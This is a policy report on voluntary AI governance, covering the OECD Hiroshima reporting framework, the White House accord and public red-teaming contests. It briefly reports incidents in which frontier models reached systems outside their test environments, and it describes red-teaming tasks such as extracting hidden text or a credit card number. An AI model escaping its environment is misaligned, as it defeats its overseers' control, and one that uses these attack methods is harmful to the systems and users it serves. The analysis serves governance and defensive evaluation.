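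The code is more demanding on reporting than the Seoul commitments. Under the code, organisations should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, with details of their safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming. The Seoul companies promised to publish a framework and report on how they carry it out, which doesn't necessarily produce test results for each model.

#### The OECD reporting framework

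The code had no monitoring system at first. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 urged the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to develop one, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD turned the code's actions into a questionnaire, launched it in February 2025 and published 25 reports that year. Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that the answers varied widely, partly because the questionnaire had so little structure.

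The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026. It has different questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or use AI, and it covers AI agents, which can carry out tasks with limited supervision (OECD, 2026). Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations claim a practice and see what they mean by it.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires a participating organisation to answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. The OECD publishes the answers in full. Its staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible place, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but not whether the answers are true.

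The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026, and the OECD's public list shows four more by 19 November. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in 2026. Mistral AI pledged in May to report but was not on the list by 19 November. Most other participants, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea, are not frontier developers. This breadth suits the OECD's aim of involving smaller organisations, but a high number of reports does not mean that most frontier developers take part.

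The answers on agents show how the questionnaire can reveal gaps in risk assessment. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or use agents, and 20 of those described specific ways of identifying the risks. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that only eight described assessments that covered an agent's tools, data and connected systems as well as the model itself. These findings rest on what the organisations chose to report about themselves.

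The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for failing to report on time, giving inaccurate information or acting contrary to its own report. But OECD staff don't verify the answers, so someone else would usually have to discover that a report was inaccurate or that the organisation had acted contrary to it. A removed organisation would lose little more than its place on a web page, and the OECD tells readers that a listing is neither an endorsement nor proof that an organisation follows the code.

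### The New Delhi commitments

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. Signatories included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* quotes the minister naming other Indian companies, including Soket.

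The companies made two promises. The first was to help governments understand how people use AI, through what the minister called "anonymised and aggregated insights", according to the Daily Excelsior. Officials could use them to make policy on jobs and skills. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) reported that the second was to evaluate models in more languages and local settings.

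Nolan describes the promises on multilingual testing and usage data as safety commitments, which is only partly right. Testing in more languages can reveal dangerous failures that English tests miss, but the usage data mainly serves economic policy. Neither promise addresses the central question of the Seoul commitments, which is when a developer should stop developing or deploying a model. The usage data could still be valuable, because companies have detailed records of how people use their models and governments mostly do not.

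### The promises compared

| Instrument | Precision | Deadline | Reporting duty | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley company policies, 2023 | Nine topics, with answers written by each company | Before the summit | Publish a policy | None |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | 11 broad actions, no thresholds | None | Transparency report for each significant release | None in the code |
| OECD reporting framework, 2025, revised 2026 | Set questions based on the code | Every 12 months | Answer all questions for publication in full | Possible removal from the OECD list |
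| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Thresholds that each company sets, with a promise to stop in the extreme case | Framework due by the Paris summit, February 2025 | Publish the framework, how the company carries it out, and any changes | None |
| New Delhi commitments, 2026 | Two general aims | None known | Share aggregated usage data | None known |

The Seoul and Hiroshima texts would work better together than either does alone. A developer that followed both would publish its threshold before testing a model and its results at release, so outsiders could compare the two. Outsiders would still depend on the developer's own tests, because neither text gives them a right to examine the model. Lawmakers in California and the EU have since based legal duties on the idea of a published framework, while the White House has continued to seek promises directly from companies.

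## What have direct talks between governments and AI companies produced?

Talks between the White House and AI companies produced voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2026, as well as a voluntary scheme under which companies show the government a model before releasing it. None of these carries a penalty. The first deadlines under the 2026 commitments fall on 31 December, so nobody can yet judge whether the companies have met them. AI executives also met the G7 leaders at their June 2026 summit in Évian, France, but the meeting produced no binding commitments.

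### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies made promises to Biden's White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability made matching promises on 12 September. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), the companies agreed to test their products internally and externally before release, and to invest in cybersecurity and protection against insider threats. They also agreed to label AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and to share information about risks and vulnerabilities.

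These were promises about general good practice. A company had to arrange external testing, for instance, but didn't have to name a test result that would keep a product off the market, a requirement the Seoul signatories later accepted. The promises were still specific enough for researchers to score companies on them in later years.

The Biden administration treated the commitments as a first step. It was already preparing an executive order and planned to pursue bipartisan legislation. Biden signed the order that October. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

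### Executive Order 14409

Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on 21 May 2026 but rejected the draft hours beforehand. David Sacks, his former "AI czar", had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR. Senior aides then persuaded Trump that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. He approved a revised version on the night of 1 June and signed it the next day, without a public ceremony. The main change was that aides cut the government's pre-release review period for models from 90 days to 30.

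Most of the order is about defending computer systems. Officials presented it that way in the White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The part on frontier models is Section 3, in which Trump told agencies to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has four main elements:

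1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets that definition.
3. The developer may give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
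4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. Partners may get a model well before the public does, so the government could see it earlier than those reports imply. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that gave officials access for only three days would still comply with the order.

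The scheme is also narrower than its name suggests, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking would not be "covered" even if it could help someone make a biological weapon, one of the dangers ministers singled out at Seoul.

Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about how much testing the order provides for. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order never mentions testing directly and gives no purpose for the access period beyond identifying covered models. Both readings are defensible, because the NSA's benchmark is a form of evaluation, whatever the order calls it, but only determines whether a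 model is covered. The order doesn't specify what officials should do with the rest of the 30 days, or what should happen if they find something alarming.

Tanner and colleagues also found it unclear how the scheme would relate to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute), which has its own testing agreements with developers. Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work, while the center's parent agency is only consulted.

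Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each welcomed the order as an important step. The order posed little risk to them, since Trump ruled out using Section 3 to require a licence or approval for new models.

#### The unpublished framework

The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August. Three days later, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington to review a draft of the framework, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The White House had no plans to publish it, and only companies that might take part would know the details. It was unclear whether the draft was final.

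The government and AI companies had already begun cooperating without a finished framework. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

These companies had recently seen that the government could restrict their models without their consent. In June it had placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which in effect took both models off the market. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before the company made them available again. Order 14409 does not grant this power, but a developer deciding whether to volunteer a model would have good reason to take the episode into account. This is a major difference from the summits, where the host government usually has little legal power over the companies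 it invites.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September 2026 the White House was under pressure to do more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

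#### Who wrote it and who signed

The idea for the pledge came from a company. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a conversation involving Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg then sent a draft to other executives and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it. Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text before the companies agreed to it at a White House lunch on 29 September.

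Trump signed it together with these six executives:

| Company | Signatory |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei |
| Google | Sundar Pichai |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang |
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Elon Musk |

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch. Both had made the 2023 commitments and signed the Seoul ones. Of the seven companies that made the first White House commitments, only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the accord.

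#### The four layers

The accord starts from the principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Companies that train and deploy frontier models then commit to four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
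2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

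The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The third layer goes further than the Seoul commitments, which did not require outside evaluation. The first layer's promise about hacking is unusually easy for outsiders to check, because the owner of a hacked system may well notice.

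The words "as intended" are a weakness, because the auditor compares a company's controls with the company's own intentions. Suppose a developer builds a monitor to catch only crude hacking attempts, and it catches them all. An auditor could truthfully report that the monitor works as intended, even if it missed a model's subtler attempts. A good auditor might point out the gap, but none of the four layers requires this. They also don't require a company to publish the audit, set a risk threshold or stop work on a dangerous model.

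#### "Morally binding"

Trump's phrase has no legal duty behind it. The accord sets no penalty for companies that break their commitments, and at first it had no timetable. Some press accounts described the four layers as mandatory, while the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, described them as steps the document only urged. The companies did commit to the steps, but the accord does not make it illegal to abandon them.

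No regulator enforces the accord. At the signing, Trump suggested that about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Earlier that day he had promised that the government would not limit AI development. The signatories said that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", but set no date.

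In early October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*, its role is to coordinate among consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups. This is a much weaker role than enforcement, though the task force later pressed the companies for dates.

### The deadlines set in December

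The task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, met representatives of all six companies on 3 December 2026. The White House published the resulting dates that evening, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company should have | By |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team watching over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
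| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for its technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent directors (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the accord easier to check. By New Year, journalists can ask each company to name its auditor, and any company without one will have missed a deadline it accepted. Rugaber and colleagues noted in September that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, so some may need little new work to meet the December deadlines.

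Later stages remain vague. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards due in January are internal, so one company's minimum could be much lower than another's. The wording for the board review is weaker than for the other steps. Each company only "will aim to" have its committee meet by 31 January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Missing any of the dates carries no penalty.

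In the same statement, officials and companies jointly repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Ongoing talks also let the two sides agree on what to tell the public about a new risk. This can prevent panic, but it also lets them play down a risk together, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened.

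### The G7 leaders' lunch at Évian

France hosted the G7 summit at Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026 and invited AI executives to a working lunch with the leaders, a step Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented. The executives came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI, the software company Salesforce and several start-ups.

At the lunch, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a U.S.-led coalition to set AI rules and standards. The meeting was private, but a source told CNBC what Amodei said, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Amodei reportedly proposed cooperation on access to frontier models and on trade in chips and critical components, with China excluded. He also wanted countries to work together on the risks of AI in cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

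Canada supported the idea of a coalition, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that leaders from other countries had acknowledged that the United States could lead on standards. This is one participant's account, and OpenAI favoured the idea. Others described the lunch as a conversation rather than a negotiation.

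The summit's official texts contained little on frontier AI. The leaders adopted nine declarations, one of which called for age-appropriate AI systems for children. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, although the G7's own reporting framework had been updated only weeks earlier.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, described the executives' offer in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) as a request for governments to share some oversight responsibilities with the companies through a common process for setting standards. He thought the G7 should accept if governments and civil society also helped write the standards and the standards were enforceable.

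His conditions matter because a standard can lock in the existing practices of whoever writes it. If developers alone decided how much testing was enough, the slowest of them would have a strong reason to want a low minimum. The September accord met neither condition. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly about standards, but they gave civil society no role and made nothing enforceable.

### Arguments for and against direct talks

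Defenders of direct talks point first to their speed. About a week passed between Zuckerberg's conversation at the state dinner and the signing of the accord, far less time than a law or a treaty needs. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start and an accord that the whole industry could come ...". BGR made a similar case for the June order, calling a voluntary framework "a workable starting point" even for those who disliked the 30-day window. But the speed applies mostly to the signing, as the companies took another nine weeks to agree dates for the accord's first steps.

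Flexibility is the argument that appeals most to the administration. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, and that innovation includes better ways of making models safe. The best test for a dangerous capability may change within months, so this is a reasonable argument against writing detailed tests into law. It is a weaker argument against legally requiring an audit.

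The companies also bring expertise that officials lack. Responding to the June order, Lehane argued that safety frameworks should be "informed by technical expertise", but he also called for democratic institutions and broad input from others. The White House got the companies' expertise on its August draft but not that broad input, because it didn't show the draft to the public.

That secrecy drew the sharpest criticism of the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the decision not to publish it "baffling" and rejected the idea of "secret, voluntary rules" for the world's most important technology, Forlini reported. Keeping the benchmark itself secret makes sense, because developers could train their models to pass a published test and attackers could learn from it. But officials could publish the rest of the framework, including which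 companies take part, how long a review lasts and what happens when a model worries them, without revealing any test questions.

Other critics object to self-policing itself. Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying on it so heavily and pointed to the recent hacking incidents, whose consequences he expects to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord does not address that race, so a company that delays a model because of an audit has no assurance that its competitors will do the same.

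Financial ties between the two sides make self-policing harder to trust. The Straits Times reported that Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. This does not prove that the donation influenced the accord, but a public regulator could not have accepted such a gift from a company it supervised.

Even the accord's supporters disagree about how much it achieved. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu read as declaring the job done. Amodei, who had just signed the accord, told reporters that ways to address the risks were "still under discussion".

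The last objection is that these arrangements depend on one administration. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes American policy as back where it started 17 months after Trump revoked Biden's order, now that he has introduced a voluntary review. The next president could revoke Order 14409 just as quickly, and the events of May 2026 suggest that Trump might also change his mind. In principle, the accord could outlast the administration, since the companies can keep their auditors and board committees without White House help. But the December deadlines exist because Clayton's task force asked for them, and the accord gives no other body the job of following up on them.

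## What do public red-teaming events and joint government tests add?

Public red-teaming events and joint government tests have changed how people test AI models more than what companies may release. Their clearest contribution to the rules is a guide for evaluators, which government institutes from nine countries and the EU completed in July 2026. The guide is voluntary, like most of what these forums produce.

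A test can influence rules even when its participants sign no agreement. It gives officials and companies the same evidence, such as how often a model fails at a given task. It also establishes names for types of failure, which lawmakers need before they can require testing for them. Organisers can try out a reporting procedure and learn what proof a complaint needs and who should answer it. A developer that has already let outsiders attack its model will find it harder to argue later that outside testing is impractical.

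### DEF CON 31: the first large public test

The first large public red-teaming event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. The Biden administration had announced it that May at a White House meeting with AI companies, and the White House science office helped design it (Mislove, 2023, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*). Participants attacked models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI (Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*).

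The organisers set 21 tasks and linked each to a principle in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House document. One task was to make a chatbot get a sum wrong, and another was to make it reveal a hidden credit card number. Participants submitted the conversations in which they thought they had succeeded, and graders judged whether they had. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which graders accepted 2,702. The slides give an acceptance rate of 45%, but those figures work out to 42%.

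Hackers' success varied widely by task. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that graders accepted 76% of attempts to get faulty maths from a chatbot, 61% of attempts to make one invent a place, and only 20% of attempts to make one excuse human rights violations. Familiar hacking tricks mostly failed, but questions containing a false assumption often worked.

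The organisers' final report, summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), warned that innocent users may steer a chatbot towards the answer they want to hear. This was useful evidence for anyone writing rules, because people often make false assumptions without meaning any harm. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the report, argued that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate attacks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe.

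Nobody could use the results to hold a particular company to account or to say whose safeguards were worst. The dataset did not show which developer's model had produced which answer, though this anonymity may have made it easier to persuade eight competitors to take part. The models also weren't comparable, because some developers supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied whole systems with extra layers of protection. Staff from two of the participating developers, Google and Cohere, co-wrote the report, which says its writers worked independently.

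Organisers and officials have also disagreed about whether the event found anything new. Mislove, a White House official, wrote the same month that it had shown external red-teaming to be effective at identifying novel risks and had helped create norms for continuous outside testing. The organisers were still analysing the results then. AI Village, which hosted the event, later concluded in *Generative Red Team 3* that it "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws". AI Village was promoting a different format by then, which gave it some reason to criticise the first one. Its conclusion is still stronger evidence than Mislove's early praise, because AI Village was judging its own event. The claim about norms is easier to accept, since the event did show that large developers would let thousands of strangers test their models.

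### Flaw reporting at DEF CON 32 and after

In August 2024 the organisers replaced set tasks with a reporting procedure. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. They filed 200 reports in two days and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

Computer security already has a well-developed system for reporting vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. The organisers wanted to extend it to "flaws", meaning unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and scope. A flaw can cause harm without an attacker. For example, when lawyers filed court documents citing cases that a chatbot had made up, the lawyers, their clients and the court all suffered.

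The procedure had several steps:

1. The developer published a model card, a document setting out what the model was for and how well it should perform.
2. A participant collected evidence that the model behaved differently, while the software recorded every prompt and answer.
3. The participant wrote a report arguing that the behaviour contradicted the model card.
4. A panel from the developer and its safety partner judged whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it really contradicted the documentation.
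5. If the panel agreed, it paid the participant and could change the model card.

The panel returned most reports at the first check. Many participants had found only a single bad answer, which any probabilistic model will sometimes give, and the panel wanted evidence of a pattern. During the first day it began paying $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for a systematic one. Participants could mass-produce some kinds of single failure, so that evening the panel stopped paying for them. A security engineer frustrated by the first rejections later demonstrated broader failures and earned $2,350.

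One report led directly to a change in the documentation. The model card implied that OLMo could handle all common uses, but a participant with a background in policy research showed that it readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The panel added a statement that the model was not meant to give legal advice. While handling reports, the panel also discovered that it had connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than it intended.

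The organisers had made the model card too ambitious so that participants would have plenty of claims to disprove. A real developer has an incentive to write a vague model card, which leaves little to contradict. The White House accord's audits have a similar weakness, since they compare a company's controls with the company's own intentions. If lawmakers wanted to base a duty on flaw reports, they would also have to set a minimum for what developers must claim.

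The event was also easier to run than one for a commercial frontier model would be. OLMo is unusually open, and its developer wanted criticism. The panel could talk to participants in person, and most participants had similar skills. McGregor and colleagues expect reports from a wider public would need reviewers with more specialised knowledge, for example of medicine or a particular culture.

According to AI Village, the second event also showed that faulty evaluations could give false assurance. The organisers had assumed that the evaluations behind the model card were accurate. They therefore designed a third event, for 2025, in which participants would earn bounties for finding errors and gaps in the evaluations. A developer that relies on a faulty evaluation may not notice when a model crosses a threshold in its frontier safety framework.

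Commercial contests now offer much larger prizes. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan relaunched its public contest with $300,000 for people who can defeat the safeguards of leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The new version focuses on AI agents. A larger prize should attract more skilled attackers, but whether it improves the rules depends on how much the organisers and developers publish.

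### Singapore's multilingual challenges

Most red-teaming has concentrated on English and on the concerns of North America and Western Europe. In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates the country's digital industry, tried to correct this. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes how 54 experts from nine Asia-Pacific countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, tested four models for cultural bias, using English and their own languages. Another 308 people took part online.

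The preparation was more careful than at DEF CON 31. Before the event, the experts held workshops to agree on the three kinds of bias that mattered most in each country, such as caste in India and physical appearance in South Korea. The participants then questioned the models as ordinary users would, without knowing which company had made each one. Participants in Singapore flagged 2,209 answers, and trained annotators judged 1,335 of them harmful. Online participants flagged another 3,104, of which the annotators judged 1,887 harmful.

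Of the successful in-person attempts, 86% took only one message, so people can provoke bias without a determined attack. About 69% of the successful attempts were in regional languages. This suggests that safeguards work less well outside English, but IMDA cautions that participants' fluency also affected the figure. The exercise could not rank the models because participants asked each one different questions.

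Annotation was the hardest part. Annotators had to label every answer "harmful" or "not harmful" and often disagreed about borderline cases. Some questions also forced a model to choose between two groups, and it may have picked the first one mentioned. For these reasons, IMDA treated its results as indicative.

The second challenge, in January 2026, avoided much of this subjectivity by testing for data leakage. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), more than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract hidden text from simulated AI applications. An attempt succeeded if the application revealed the text, so nobody had to judge how harmful an answer was. Participants attempted the same seven tasks in English and in a regional language.

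IMDA sorted the attacks into four categories. In three of them, the regional-language applications failed more often than the English ones. The largest gap was 53% of attempts compared with 22% in English. In the fourth category, the English applications failed more often, at 38% compared with 26%. Applications sometimes leaked data and sometimes blocked an identical request, so a developer that tests each request only once could miss a serious weakness. Both underlying models were small and open, so a regulator can't use these rates to predict how a frontier model would perform.

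Chinese institutions took part in both challenges (the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in the first and Concordia AI in the second), although China does not belong to the network of government testing institutes. A test with a narrow subject and no declaration to sign appears to be one of the easier ways for Chinese and other experts to work together.

### Government institutes and access before release

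Public events usually test the finished product, including its safeguards, while government institutes can also try to measure what a model could do without those safeguards. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute around the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own the same week, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The British institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

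MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the American institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities. The institute added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had not announced one with Meta or Nvidia, which both signed the White House accord in September. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord.

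NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers give CAISI access to models before release, and that CAISI can continue testing them afterwards. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can see the underlying abilities. Experts from other parts of government may join in, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that remained unreleased.

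A model should be tested without safeguards to find out whether it has crossed a capability threshold. A public contest could show whether a filter for harmful answers works, while an institute with access to the model without safeguards could measure what would happen if someone got past the filter.

The public learns much less from these tests than from the DEF CON and Singapore events. In its announcement, NIST gave the number of evaluations but no results, and did not say whether any of them delayed a release. It described the changes that companies make as "voluntary product improvements". Secrecy is reasonable for weapons-related findings, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether early access makes much difference. The 30-day access order created a separate channel. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White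 House had completed its voluntary testing framework.

Government tests also go out of date quickly. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the British institute's hardest "cyber range", a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Once the strongest models can all beat this test, it can still show that they are dangerous, but it can no longer show how much more dangerous the next model is. A rule that named this test would soon need revising.

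### The institutes' joint tests

Government AI safety institutes formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is a plurilateral forum of governments, but companies and civil society groups have attended its meetings.

The first joint test, completed just before the San Francisco meeting, asked whether different institutes would get the same result from the same model. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The American, British and Singaporean institutes gave it school maths problems and a reading test in which some questions had no answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

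| Institute | Maths, after corrections (%) | Reading (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

Singapore's maths score was originally 89.9. When the institutes compared their code and records, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and had extracted the final number in different ways. The gap in reading scores arose instead because the American team had spent more time refining its instructions and had let the model reason step by step, while the other two teams had used basic instructions.

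The institutes knew that these easy tests could reveal little about safety, but the disagreement matters for risk thresholds. The British and American reading scores differ by more than nine points. In the invented example, a rise of seven points, from 57 to 64, took the model over its developer's threshold. Two competent institutes could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake. A common threshold is useful only if countries also agree on how to run the test.

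For the second exercise, in February 2025, the network tested two more open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in up to ten languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work. An AI system graded the answers on privacy, crime and similar subjects, and people who knew each language then checked them. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) found that the automated grades looked fairly similar across languages, but that the human reviewers disagreed with some of them, particularly in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A developer that relied on automated grading alone could therefore wrongly believe that its safeguards worked equally well in every language.

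The human checks had weaknesses too. Some languages had few reviewers, and they reviewed only one run of each test. The network warned readers not to treat the results as a verdict on whether either model was safe to release.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, dealt with AI agents. Australia's Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the exercise's subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. UK AISI names nine of the ten members as participants, leaving out the United States. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions a separate joint test by Singapore and South Korea of whether agents can complete routine work without leaking data.

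The first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download, so the institutes did not need a developer's permission. This made cooperation easier, but the exercises did not try the harder part of the Bletchley testing plan, sharing results on models that were not yet public. A shared test of an unreleased model would require the developer to trust several governments with commercial secrets, and those governments to trust one another with security findings.

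In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain became its coordinator. The technical work continued, but the British institute, the American institute and the network had now all dropped "safety" from their names, and the word also disappeared from the New Delhi declaration two months later.

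### Is red-teaming evidence or display?

Governments and companies began to promise red-teaming before anyone had agreed what it involved. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) compared recent industry cases with the research literature. They found that exercises differed in their purpose, what was tested, who did the testing, the resources testers had, and the decisions that followed. They accepted that red-teaming can be valuable, but warned that presenting it as a solution to every risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them.

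The lack of a minimum standard for red-teaming is a serious problem for voluntary commitments. The Seoul commitments endorse internal and external red-teaming, and the Hiroshima code asks developers to publish the results, but neither says how much testing is enough. A company could spend an afternoon typing hostile questions into a chatbot, or pay specialists to attack the whole system for a month, and call either one red-teaming, and readers of its annual report might not be able to tell which it had done.

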